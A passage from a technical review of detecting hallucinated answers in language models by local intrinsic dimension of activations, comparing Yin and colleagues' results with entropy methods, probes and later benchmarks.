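- **HotpotQA** has questions that combine several facts, such as which of two films came first. Yin and colleagues gave the model no passage here either.

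Each dataset supplied 2,000 answers, which they scored with 500 neighbours. By the ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5, the 7B model was right on 66% of TriviaQA, 57% of CoQA, 44% of TydiQA and 26% of HotpotQA. The 13B model did five to seven percentage points better on each. (LID-GeoMLE also stayed ahead in a smaller check with two other labelling rules.)

Yin and colleagues tested all four datasets in a zero-shot setting, where the model received only an instruction, the question, and the passage if there was one. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA, they also ran a 5-shot setting, with five solved examples before the question. They left this out for CoQA and TydiQA because the passages are long.

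The five baselines were P(True), SAPLMA and three entropies computed from ten answers that the model sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

Their printed formula for semantic entropy takes a plain average of the logarithms of the group probabilities, whereas the usual entropy weights each logarithm by the group's probability. In the earlier example of Paris (0.9) and London (0.1), the usual entropy is 0.33, and the printed formula gives 1.20 once its missing minus sign is restored. This may be only a notation error, but if the code followed the printed formula, their baseline was not the semantic entropy that Kuhn and colleagues proposed.

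### Results

The AUROC values for Llama-2-7B were as follows. The average covers the four zero-shot rows above it.

| Questions | Predictive entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | P(True) | LID-MLE | LID-GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.690 | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| TydiQA | 0.590 | 0.621 | 0.705 | 0.628 | 0.608 | 0.735 | 0.738 |
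| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.624 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.536 | 0.444 | 0.701 | 0.708 |
| Zero-shot average | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.694 | 0.614 | 0.540 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA 5-shot | 0.768 | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| HotpotQA 5-shot | 0.669 | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.599 | 0.593 | 0.731 | 0.729 |

For Llama-2-13B they were:

| Questions | Predictive entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA | P(True) | LID-MLE | LID-GeoMLE |
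|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.772 |
| TydiQA | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.740 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.745 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.716 | 0.736 | 0.651 | 0.511 | 0.748 | 0.775 |
| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.578 | 0.518 | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| Zero-shot average | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.736 | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| TriviaQA 5-shot | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.699 | 0.662 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
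| HotpotQA 5-shot | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.621 | 0.581 | 0.758 | 0.769 |

LID-GeoMLE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the 13B model on HotpotQA with five examples, where semantic entropy scored 0.781 and LID-GeoMLE 0.769. The correction for curvature also helped in 11 of 12 cases, although it raised the zero-shot averages by only about 0.01.

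The advantage over semantic entropy is almost entirely in the zero-shot setting. In the four 5-shot rows, LID-GeoMLE's lead is 0.010, 0.001, 0.007 and −0.012, an average of less than 0.002. The plain LID-MLE is behind semantic entropy in three of the four. Yin and colleagues exclude the 5-shot results from their averages.

They point out that the uncertainty-based methods depend on whether the prompt contains examples and that LID is more stable. Adding five examples raises semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 and LID-GeoMLE's by about 0.02. LID's stability is a strength for someone who has no examples to put in the prompt, but someone who has five can nearly match LID's performance with semantic entropy, at least on these two datasets.

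SAPLMA did much worse than the LID detectors on both models, with average zero-shot AUROCs of 0.614 and 0.618. Yin and colleagues conclude that LID still works when it is hard to find a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones. In support, they plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The plots showed vague clusters of correct and wrong answers for CoQA and TydiQA, and no clear clusters for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. This is weak evidence. Answers could be neighbours mainly because their questions are similar, and a direction that separates true from false could exist without being visible in the plots. SAPLMA's low AUROC is better evidence, but it comes from one probe trained in one way.

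Without examples, P(True) fell below chance for the 7B model on TriviaQA (0.471) and HotpotQA (0.444), so it tended to give wrong answers a slightly higher probability of being true than correct ones. Yin and colleagues note that verbal self-assessment usually takes extra training, because models don't learn it from predicting text.

### The size of the gain

In their introduction, Yin and colleagues claim an 8% improvement in AUROC over uncertainty methods. Their results section gives that figure for TriviaQA in the zero-shot setting. For the 7B model, AUROC there rose from 0.718 to 0.771, a gain of 0.053, or 7.4% in relative terms. For the 13B model on the same dataset, LID-GeoMLE scored 0.775, a relative gain of 3.2% over the best entropy method's 0.751.

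LID-GeoMLE's average AUROC is 0.746 for the 7B model and 0.764 for the 13B model, compared with 0.694 and 0.736 for semantic entropy. In 1,000 random pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, LID-GeoMLE would therefore put about 52 more pairs in the right order than semantic entropy with the 7B model, and 28 more with the 13B model. Its average lead over the best baseline on each dataset is smaller, at 0.043 for the 7B model and 0.017 for the 13B model, because semantic entropy is not always the strongest baseline.

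The gap between the LID detectors and the entropies was smaller for the larger model because the entropies improved more, but two models are too few to show a trend.

The tables give single values without error bars. With 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers and an AUROC of 0.75, the sampling error is about 0.011 by a standard approximation. Because the detectors score the same answers, the error in the difference between two of them is usually somewhat smaller than it would be for independent measurements. The 7B leads are therefore too large to be due to chance. The 13B leads of 0.01 to 0.02 over the best baseline are individually doubtful, though they all point in the same direction. The differences in the 5-shot rows are mostly too small to be meaningful.

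If the scores of wrong and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, the LID detector, with an AUROC of 0.771, would catch 58% of wrong answers when set to wrongly flag 20% of correct ones. Semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.718, would catch 49% at the same setting. Llama-2-7B got 34% of TriviaQA wrong, so among 2,000 answers the LID detector would flag 396 of the 680 wrong ones and 264 of the 1,320 correct ones, which means about 40% of its flags would be false alarms.

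### How far apart the two groups are

Yin and colleagues also report the dimension of correct and wrong answers as groups, for 1,000 samples:

| Dataset | Answers | TwoNN | MLE | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Correct | 10.10 | 9.37 | 8.68 |
| TriviaQA | Wrong | 15.45 | 12.43 | 11.97 |
| CoQA | Correct | 16.21 | 14.50 | 13.98 |
| CoQA | Wrong | 17.79 | 16.62 | 16.10 |

All three estimators gave a higher intrinsic dimension for wrong answers than for correct ones on both datasets. TwoNN gives one number for a whole set of points, so its figures must come from treating the correct and wrong answers as separate sets. A detector can't do that, because new answers aren't labeled correct or wrong. TwoNN's agreement with the other two estimators therefore supports the claim that wrong answers form a higher-dimensional cloud, but is less relevant to whether a single answer's score is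 reliable.

The groups overlap a lot. If the GeoMLE gap of 3.3 on TriviaQA also holds for the detector's scores, an AUROC of 0.771 implies that the scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 3. The Poisson model predicts an estimation error of only about 0.5 for 500 neighbours and a dimension near 10, so most of the spread must then come from something else. Some answers have a much higher local dimension than others that are just as correct, perhaps because of their length, their subject or how many similar questions are in the reference set.

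Scores also differ between datasets. A typical correct answer on CoQA has a higher dimension (13.98) than a typical wrong answer on TriviaQA (11.97), so a threshold that works on TriviaQA would flag most correct answers on CoQA. AUROC computed separately for each dataset doesn't show this problem because it only compares answers within that dataset.

### Cost

As with a probe, the user of the detector only has to save activations that the model has already computed. If the software did not save them, the user can recover them by running the model once more on the question and finished answer. Semantic entropy needs ten sampled answers, and grouping them by meaning takes up to 90 entailment checks, two for each of the 45 pairs.

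Yin and colleagues give no running times, but the computation can be estimated by counting multiplications. Comparing one new activation with 2,000 stored ones takes about 8 million multiplications (2,000 × 4,096). Llama-2-7B needs around 7 billion to produce one token, nearly a thousand times as many. Searching for the best layer requires all the distances between 2,000 answers at 32 layers, which take about as many multiplications as generating 75 tokens. At two bytes per number, the stored activations occupy 16 megabytes for one layer and about half a gigabyte for all 32. LID-GeoMLE also needs bootstrap samples and a small regression for every answer, but these can reuse the same distances.

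Wang and colleagues timed a similar calculation, TwoNN on 10,000 answers at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It took about 10 seconds per dataset.

A probe takes even less computation to run. SAPLMA, which has three small hidden layers, needs about 1.1 million multiplications per answer. Most of the effort goes into labeling the training data. At an accuracy of 26%, a researcher would have to generate and mark almost 5,800 answers to collect the 1,500 correct ones in a HotpotQA training set.

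The LID detector avoids that work if its reference set needs no labels, but it still needs the reference set. Generating 2,000 reference answers takes as much work as sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions. Someone who already has thousands of answers to check can use those as the reference set without generating more, but someone with a single question would first have to collect answers to many others. Entropy methods work from the first question.

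## Why wrong answers might have a higher local dimension

In Yin and colleagues' data, wrong answers had a local dimension two or three higher, on average, than correct ones. The estimator doesn't use any information about whether an answer is correct, so the gap must come from some other property that wrong answers tend to have. Something similar may happen outside language. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports inflated local dimension in the faulty outputs of diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

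### Mixing human and model text

Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixture of human and model text in a hallucinated answer. But combining two groups of points doesn't necessarily produce a dimension higher than both. Suppose an answer lies where two surfaces cross, one with 8 dimensions and one with 12, and half of its neighbours are on each. The average of the logarithms in the estimator is then halfway between 1/8 and 1/12, which gives an estimate of 9.6. The estimate could exceed 12 if the activations varied along the directions of both surfaces at once, or if the answer lay off to one side of one group, where the estimator returns values that are too high. Yin and colleagues don't specify which they mean.

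Yin and colleagues looked for evidence on TriviaQA by measuring the dimension at each token of the model's wrong answers and of the reference answers to the same questions. They used a separate set of complete correct answers to find neighbours. The reference answers had a lower dimension at every position. Their dimension also fell sharply near the end, while that of the wrong answers did not. Yin and colleagues think this explains why the last token works best for detection.

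The reference answers are correct and written by people, while the others are wrong and written by the model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of correctness and authorship. A detector has to distinguish the model's wrong answers from its correct ones, but the comparison doesn't include the model's correct answers. Formatting differs too, since some reference answers are in capitals, such as "DR JOSEF VENGLOS". The fall in estimated dimension at the end of an answer may also be partly an artefact. If the neighbours were the final tokens of complete answers, a token in the middle of an answer would differ from all of them simply because of its position, and the estimate would drop at the answer's final token.

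Yin and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. These are the local dimensions at the last token for the five examples they print:

| Question | Model's own answer | Reference answer | Half human, half model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title role in the Flint films | John Cusack, 5.05 | James Coburn, 4.79 | James Garner, 6.98 |
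| Manager of Aston Villa and Celtic | Jock Stein, 6.87 | Dr Josef Venglos, 5.74 | Dr Josef Smeda, 7.46 |
| Vehicle with the licence plate SCV 1 | 007's Aston Martin DB5, 6.70 | The Popemobile, 6.72 | The Black Pearl, 7.86 |
| Butler in a J. M. Barrie play | Jeeves, 6.43 | The Admirable Crichton, 5.41 | The Admirable Bertiel, 7.29 |
| Whitcomb Judson's invention | The sewing machine, 7.49 | Zip fastener, 6.47 | Zip per1, 9.05 |

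The mixed answer has the highest dimension in all five examples, well above the reference answer. The model's own wrong answer is above the reference answer in four examples and slightly below it for the Popemobile. For the Flint question the difference is only 0.26, about the size of the estimation error if the estimate used 500 neighbours, as in the main experiments.

Yin and colleagues don't explain how they chose these five examples. The values for earlier tokens also fit their general finding only loosely. The local dimension falls at the last token in all five reference answers, by between 2.8 and 7.2, but it also falls in four of the five wrong answers. The largest fall, from 13.34 to 5.05, is in the wrong answer "John Cusack".

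All the mixed answers are wrong, and some are hardly answers at all ("Zip per1"), so their dimension could be high because they are strange and not because they have two authors. A correct mixed answer would not help separate these explanations, because a model's activations depend only on the text it processes. If the model had completed "James" with "Coburn", every activation would have been the same as for the reference answer, and the dimension would again have been 4.79. Authorship can therefore affect the dimension only through the choice of words. The model's correct answers also continue a human prompt, so the mixing hypothesis must also assume that they resemble what a person would have written and that the wrong answers do not. This makes it hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that wrong answers are unusual.

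Another experiment by Yin and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that low dimension reflects truthfulness in general. They instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B for 3,000 steps on 756 tasks with 200 examples each, and evaluated it every 300 steps. Accuracy on TriviaQA and TydiQA rose, and so did the summed local dimension of the answers. TriviaQA accuracy and the dimension also dipped together at steps 600 and 1,800. Yin and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks makes the activations richer. The detector only compares answers from the same model at the same moment, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that a higher dimension can accompany better answers as well as worse ones.

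### Machine-written text has the lower dimension

The mixing hypothesis depends on human text being simpler than model text. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) used intrinsic dimension to tell the two apart in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* and found the opposite. Human-written texts in a given language had about the same dimension, and texts by modern language models had a lower one on average. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) applied the method to Hindi and found a dimension of 6 to 7, compared with the 9 ± 1 it cites from their work for most European languages.

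The two studies measure the dimension of different sets of points. Tulchinskii and colleagues compute one dimension from all the tokens of a text, so it depends on how much those tokens differ from one another. Yin and colleagues take one token from each of many answers, so their dimension depends on how the answers near the one being scored differ from one another. The first method wouldn't work on short trivia answers such as "James Coburn", which has only three tokens.

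The same change to a text can raise one measure and lower the other. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the tokens of 2,244 texts. Shuffling increased the dimension of the token cloud within a text. But when they used the last tokens of short passages from many texts, as Emily Cheng and colleagues had done, shuffling lowered the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the increase to the tokens of a shuffled text being harder to predict, and the decrease to the last tokens of shuffled passages being less likely to share semantic content.

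Tulchinskii and colleagues' result doesn't refute Yin and colleagues' measurements, but it removes a reason to expect them. If human text were simpler than model text in every respect, it should also have the lower dimension within a text, but its dimension is higher. The mixing hypothesis would need a separate argument for why model text is more complex across answers, and Yin and colleagues only assume that it is.

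### A trace of uncertainty

The dimension may rise when a model is uncertain. *D-Score* (2026), which proposes a detector based on how many directions the activations of a single text use, gives a possible reason. When a text contains an unsupported claim that conflicts with the model's internal representation, the activations may have to encode both the claim and weaker signals of uncertainty. The mixing hypothesis is similar, but it involves a mixture of human and model text.

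Viswanathan and colleagues tested the connection with uncertainty in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their measure of uncertainty is average surprisal,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token of the text before seeing it. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. They took the first 1,024 tokens of each of the 2,244 texts and estimated the dimension of each token cloud. In all four models, texts with higher surprisal had a higher dimension, from the early layers onwards. For OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7. In a separate test, replacing just 10% of a text's words with random ones already increased the dimension.

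They explain this by working back from the model's output. The model turns the last layer's activation into a score for each possible token by a linear map, so the cloud of scores has nearly the same dimension as the cloud of activations (the logarithms of the two have a correlation of 0.98). It then converts the scores into probabilities, and a cloud with more dimensions tends to go with probabilities that are spread over more tokens. As an illustration, suppose that a model's predictions were drawn evenly from all possible probability distributions over $D$ tokens, which form a set of $D-1$ dimensions. The average entropy of a prediction would be

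$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{D}\approx \log D - 0.42.$$

It would be 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20. Finally, the average entropy of the predictions over a long text is almost equal to the average surprisal. The middle step is the weakest, because the correlation between the dimension of the scores and the entropy was 0.6 in Llama 3 8B, and Viswanathan and colleagues prove the relation only in the toy case.

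The detector uses the other kind of cloud, for which the evidence is much weaker. Viswanathan and colleagues compare their results for OPT-6.7B with earlier ones by Cheng and colleagues, who estimated the dimension of last tokens across whole datasets. The correlation between dimension and surprisal was 0.51 with one estimator, 0.13 with TwoNN, and −0.46 in a comparison across several models and datasets that used more distant neighbours. Only the first was statistically significant. These correlations are across whole datasets, so they don't show whether the local dimension of one answer follows the model's uncertainty about that answer.

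Even within a text, the connection between local dimension and prediction entropy varies by layer. Viswanathan and colleagues used the tuned lens, which decodes a layer's activations into next-token predictions, and compared the dimension at each layer with the entropy of those predictions. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20 of 32 and became positive only in late layers. The LID detector usually uses activations from a middle layer.

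If local dimension reflects a model's uncertainty, it should miss errors that the model makes confidently, such as Cho and colleagues' example of a model asserting that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Combining local dimension with semantic entropy should also add little, because both would carry the same information. Yin and colleagues' results don't test either prediction. In their experiments, the LID detector outperformed entropy when the prompt contained no examples, but a less noisy measure of the same uncertainty could do that too.

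Confident errors may be a problem for any detector that reads activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored knowledge rather than whether the answer is true. Detectors worked when the output was detached from the input, but struggled when a wrong answer came from the same recall process as a correct one, which happened more often on popular topics. If so, a wrong answer about a little-known film might produce an unusual activation, while a wrong answer about a famous film would produce one similar to a correct answer's.

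### Distance from typical answers

A wrong answer could also have a high local dimension just because it is far from the reference answers. This is most plausible if the reference set contains only correct answers, but it could also happen with a mixed set if wrong answers tend to be about obscure subjects, which have few similar questions nearby.

Correct and wrong answers would then differ only in position, and Cho and colleagues found that this is largely true. In their data, the activations of correct and wrong answers form two clouds of similar shape with different centres, which they call a mean shift. Assigning each answer to the cloud with the nearer centre worked about as well as a trained probe. Also allowing the clouds to have different spreads raised AUROC by only 0.01 on Qwen2-7B. A score based on how densely each group was packed around the answer did worse than one based on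 distance to the two centres. Giving each group two or three centres also made detection worse, which suggests that each group is a single cloud.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a result consistent with this in three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where small neural networks rarely beat linear probes by more than 0.01 in AUROC. A linear probe is the best possible classifier for two bell-shaped clouds that differ only in position, but it would be close to useless if one cloud surrounded the other and they differed only in spread.

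A probe can easily use a mean shift, but a neighbour-based estimate can miss it. Suppose the reference set contains equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and their clouds differ only in their mean and are each symmetric about their centre. Reflecting every point through the midpoint between the two centres swaps the clouds without changing any distance. Local dimension therefore has the same distribution in both groups, and the detector's AUROC is 0.5 however far apart the clouds are.

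The symmetry breaks if one group is larger, but swapping the group sizes would still reflect the AUROC around 0.5. If a dataset with 26% correct answers gave an AUROC of 0.6, the same clouds with 74% correct answers would give 0.4. A detector that relied on the shift alone would therefore be unlikely to have an AUROC on the same side of 0.5 for every dataset. But Yin and colleagues' detector had an AUROC above 0.7 on all four datasets for the 7B model, although the model's accuracy ranged from 26% to 66%.

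If the activations of wrong answers are shifted away from those of correct answers, measuring both against a reference set of correct answers would give wrong answers a higher local dimension on every dataset. But a shift alone wouldn't explain a difference when each group's dimension is estimated separately, because moving a cloud of points doesn't change the distances within it. Yin and colleagues estimated the groups separately with TwoNN on TriviaQA and report a dimension of 10.1 for correct answers and 15.5 for wrong ones. In that dataset at least, wrong answers seem to vary in more directions as well as being shifted. Part of this could be due to the questions, because their data has only one answer per question, so the wrong answers come from different and presumably harder questions than the correct ones. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a correct and a wrong answer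 to the same question.

Their conclusion about spread also rests on narrower evidence than their conclusion about position. They found the shift in the full activations, but they compared the shapes of the clouds only within eight directions chosen for their relation to the labels. Those tests would miss any extra variation among wrong answers in the thousands of other directions. However, they also ran the LID detector on the full activations, and its AUROC was close to chance, which is more direct evidence against a difference in local dimension in their data.

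Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, found that correct answers to the same question clustered more tightly than wrong ones, perhaps because a date, for example, can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. They had ten models answer 200 questions 150 times each, and kept questions that a model answered correctly several times. However, they compared the answers using a separate sentence encoder rather than the models' own activations. A looser cluster also doesn't necessarily have a higher dimension, since doubling all the distances leaves the local dimension unchanged.

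### Observations that would separate the explanations

The easiest test is to change the reference set, because this requires no new answers. A researcher would score the same answers against only correct ones, then against only wrong ones. If the dimension mostly measures distance, the correct answers would be farther from the reference set in the second case, and the detector's ranking would reverse. If wrong answers have a higher dimension because of uncertainty or mixing, they should still score higher, though the gap might shrink. Researchers could also rank the answers by their distance to the nearest reference points. If that worked as well as the local dimension, the result could be explained without referring to dimension.

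Testing whether uncertainty explains the higher local dimension requires wrong answers that a model gives every time. A researcher could sample ten answers to each question and keep only the questions on which all ten agree, so that semantic entropy is zero, then compare the local dimension of the correct and wrong answers. If uncertainty explains the difference, little or none should remain. The mixing hypothesis predicts that the difference persists, because a confident wrong answer still departs from human text. The distance explanation also predicts a difference if the reference set contains only correct answers.

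The best test of the mixing hypothesis uses wrong answers that people wrote and the model only reads. Without model-written text there is no mixture, so wrong answers should have no higher dimension than correct ones. Cho and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test, because the models read answers from a dataset of common misconceptions. The mixing hypothesis predicts their near-chance result, but so do the other explanations. Models tend to be confident in common misconceptions, so uncertainty would give little signal, and a mean shift would give none with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in the reference set.

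## Later comparisons with probes and uncertainty-based detectors

Yin and colleagues reported that LID-GeoMLE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons and did much better than a trained probe. Two studies from 2026 ran LID as a baseline on newer models, and in both it scored close to chance.

### Five sets of questions with generated answers

Wang and colleagues mainly compared rules for choosing a probe's layer, but they also ran LID and several uncertainty-based detectors on the same answers. Their main experiments used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They tested on CoQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which Yin and colleagues also used, and added SQuAD, which has questions about encyclopedia passages, and PsiLoQA, which was built for hallucination detection. The models received a passage with each question for CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA,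 but only the question for TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

For each question, the model wrote one answer of at most 30 tokens, with little randomness, for the detectors to evaluate. It also wrote ten other answers with more randomness for the detectors that compare samples. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly; otherwise, a language model judged whether it was correct. The probe was a small neural network that took the last token's activation at one layer as input. It was trained on 9,000 answers per dataset, with 1,000 more used to choose the best version. The test sets had between 7,405 and 10,000 answers.

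For LID, they followed Yin and colleagues in using the layer just above the one with the highest dimension. They don't specify the number of neighbours or the reference set, so it's hard to tell how closely their baseline matches the original. They do thank Fan Yin, presumably the first author of the 2024 paper, for helpful discussions.

The table gives AUROC values when every detector uses the answer up to its last token. EigenScore is a label-free score based on the activations of several sampled answers. The probe column uses the paper's own rule for choosing a layer, FEPoID, which had the highest average on both models.

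| Model | Questions | LID | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CoQA | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.671 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 0.528 | 0.570 | 0.552 | 0.530 | 0.638 |
| Llama | HotpotQA | 0.517 | 0.710 | 0.445 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.499 | 0.686 | 0.551 | 0.588 | 0.752 |
| Llama | PsiLoQA | 0.599 | 0.360 | 0.608 | 0.508 | 0.786 |
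| Llama | Average | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.531 | 0.550 | 0.725 |
| Mistral | CoQA | 0.527 | 0.720 | 0.577 | 0.709 | 0.847 |
| Mistral | SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.751 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | HotpotQA | 0.552 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.497 | 0.676 | 0.735 | 0.727 | 0.850 |
| Mistral | PsiLoQA | 0.645 | 0.611 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.903 |
| Mistral | Average | 0.558 | 0.674 | 0.656 | 0.714 | 0.853 |

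On the three datasets that both studies used, LID-GeoMLE had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 with Llama-2-7B in 2024. In this comparison, LID's were between 0.50 and 0.55. With 10,000 answers, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.006, so the two TriviaQA values are indistinguishable from chance. Most of the other Mistral values are too high to be explained by chance, but the signal is weak. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with Mistral's average AUROC of 0.558 would catch 26% of wrong answers when set to wrongly flag 20% of correct ones. Predictive entropy would catch 42% and the probe 74%.

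The Llama results are poor evidence against LID in particular, because semantic entropy did just as badly, averaging 0.531. Predictive entropy fell to 0.360 on PsiLoQA, far below chance. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, which hurt every detector. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so its results are a better test. On Mistral, predictive entropy, semantic entropy and EigenScore averaged between 0.656 and 0.714, while LID averaged 0.558 on the same answers and labels.

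The gap between LID and the probe matters less because the probe learned from 9,000 labelled answers. The probe's performance also depended heavily on its layer. Across the seven rules for choosing the layer that Wang and colleagues tried, its average AUROC ranged from 0.603 to 0.725 on Llama and from 0.739 to 0.853 on Mistral. But even with the worst rule, the probe's average was higher than LID's.

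PsiLoQA is the only dataset on which LID clearly outperformed predictive entropy. It did so for both models, but semantic entropy outperformed LID in both cases.

### Correct and wrong answers to the same question

Cho and colleagues tested LID on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen because people often answer them with a misconception. Each question comes with correct and wrong answers prepared by people. The model processes the question followed by one of these answers, without generating any text, and the researchers store the last token's activation.

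They used the plain maximum-likelihood estimate with 20 neighbours, drawn from a reference set that mixed correct and wrong answers. They ran this on nine of their 11 models. For comparison, they used a rule based on class averages, which works as follows:

1. Take activations with known labels and find the eight directions along which they vary most closely with the labels, a method called partial least squares.
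2. Describe each activation by its position along these eight directions.
3. Average the positions of the correct answers to get $\mu_c$, and those of the wrong answers to get $\mu_i$.
4. Score a new answer $x$ by how much closer it is to the first average than to the second.

The score is

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}.$$

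An answer at distance 2 from the average for correct answers and 3 from the average for wrong ones gets a score of 0.73. Cho and colleagues also ran a version that skips the first two steps and compares distances in the full activation space. Both versions used labels from questions that were not in the test set.

| Model | LID | Class averages, all directions | Class averages, eight directions |
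|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.513 | 0.719 | 0.777 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.511 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.516 | 0.833 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.561 | 0.842 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.515 | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.515 | 0.808 | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.526 | 0.864 | 0.912 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.512 | 0.910 | 0.944 |

LID's AUROC is on average 0.34 below that of the eight-direction rule. Even these low values slightly overstate LID's performance, because Cho and colleagues treated either high or low dimension as suspect for each model, depending on which gave the higher AUROC. With this method, the AUROC can't fall below 0.5. If the test used all 817 pairs, the sampling error would be about 0.014, and a detector with no information would score about 0.511 on average. Six of the nine values are between 0.511 and 0.516. LID's AUROC is clearly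 above what noise would produce only for GPT-2-Medium and Qwen2-7B.

A separate table in the same paper compares features that need no labels. Local dimension has a somewhat higher AUROC there than in the main test, at 0.547 for GPT-2, 0.578 for Mistral-7B and 0.590 for Llama-3.2-1B, but the reported variation of 0.04 to 0.06 could account for most of the difference. The length of the activation vector, a much simpler quantity, did better than local dimension on Mistral-7B (0.621) and Llama-3.2-1B (0.608).

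Using 20 neighbours put LID at a disadvantage, since Yin and colleagues used 500. But the extra noise can't by itself explain an AUROC of 0.51. In Yin and colleagues' TriviaQA data, the scores of wrong and correct answers differed by 3.3, with a standard deviation of about 3 within each group. Estimating a dimension of 10 from 20 neighbours adds an error of about 2.4, which would lower the AUROC from 0.77 to about 0.72 if the answers here differed as much. A drop to 0.51 would require the difference between correct and wrong answers to be missing, either at this small scale or altogether. It could be missing only at this scale, because Yin and colleagues' detector improved as the neighbourhood grew to include nearly the whole reference set.

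The class-average rule outperformed LID on Qwen2-7B with only ten labelled answers, scoring 0.638 against 0.561. Its score rose to 0.780 with 25 labelled answers and 0.869 with 100.

The high values for class averages depend partly on the ready-made answers. Cho and colleagues checked this on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset where they could mark an answer by its letter alone. Using Qwen2-7B's activations, the rule had an AUROC of 0.957 on ready-made answers but only 0.688 on answers the model had picked itself. The tests had 242 and 199 answers respectively, too few to measure the drop precisely, but they do show that the rule shouldn't be expected to reach 0.9 on a model's own output. Cho and colleagues didn't run LID on the model's own answers, the setting Yin and colleagues designed it for.

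### Confident errors and ordinary questions

Cho and colleagues also found that probes outperformed uncertainty-based detectors on TruthfulQA. Across four models, AUROC was 0.80 to 0.94 for a logistic-regression probe, 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True). They attribute the gap to the models' confidence in common misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), as expected, but the difference was too small to be of much use.

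The advantage almost disappears on other questions. Cho and colleagues used Qwen2-7B to compare P(True) with the class-average rule on 500 examples each from TruthfulQA and three ordinary datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), FEVER (claims to verify) and CommonsenseQA.

| Dataset | P(True) | Class averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
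| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

P(True) needs no labels and no activations, only one more prompt. A probe would add little on questions like those in the last three rows. The TruthfulQA value for P(True) isn't very stable, since the paper's other comparison gives 0.64 for the same model, but both values are far below 0.93.

These comparisons also use ready-made answers, and models judge their own less accurately. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, where each model judged answers it had generated, P(True) had an average AUROC between 0.68 and 0.77 on question answering, which is respectable but much lower than 0.93.

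### A benchmark of 16 other detectors

Li and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHalDet, doesn't include LID. It is still the best guide to what LID would have to beat, because its detectors all score the same answers with the same labels. The models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues sampled five extra answers per question for the methods that need them, and trained probes on 60% of each dataset. These are average AUROC values over eight question-answering datasets for seven of the detectors:

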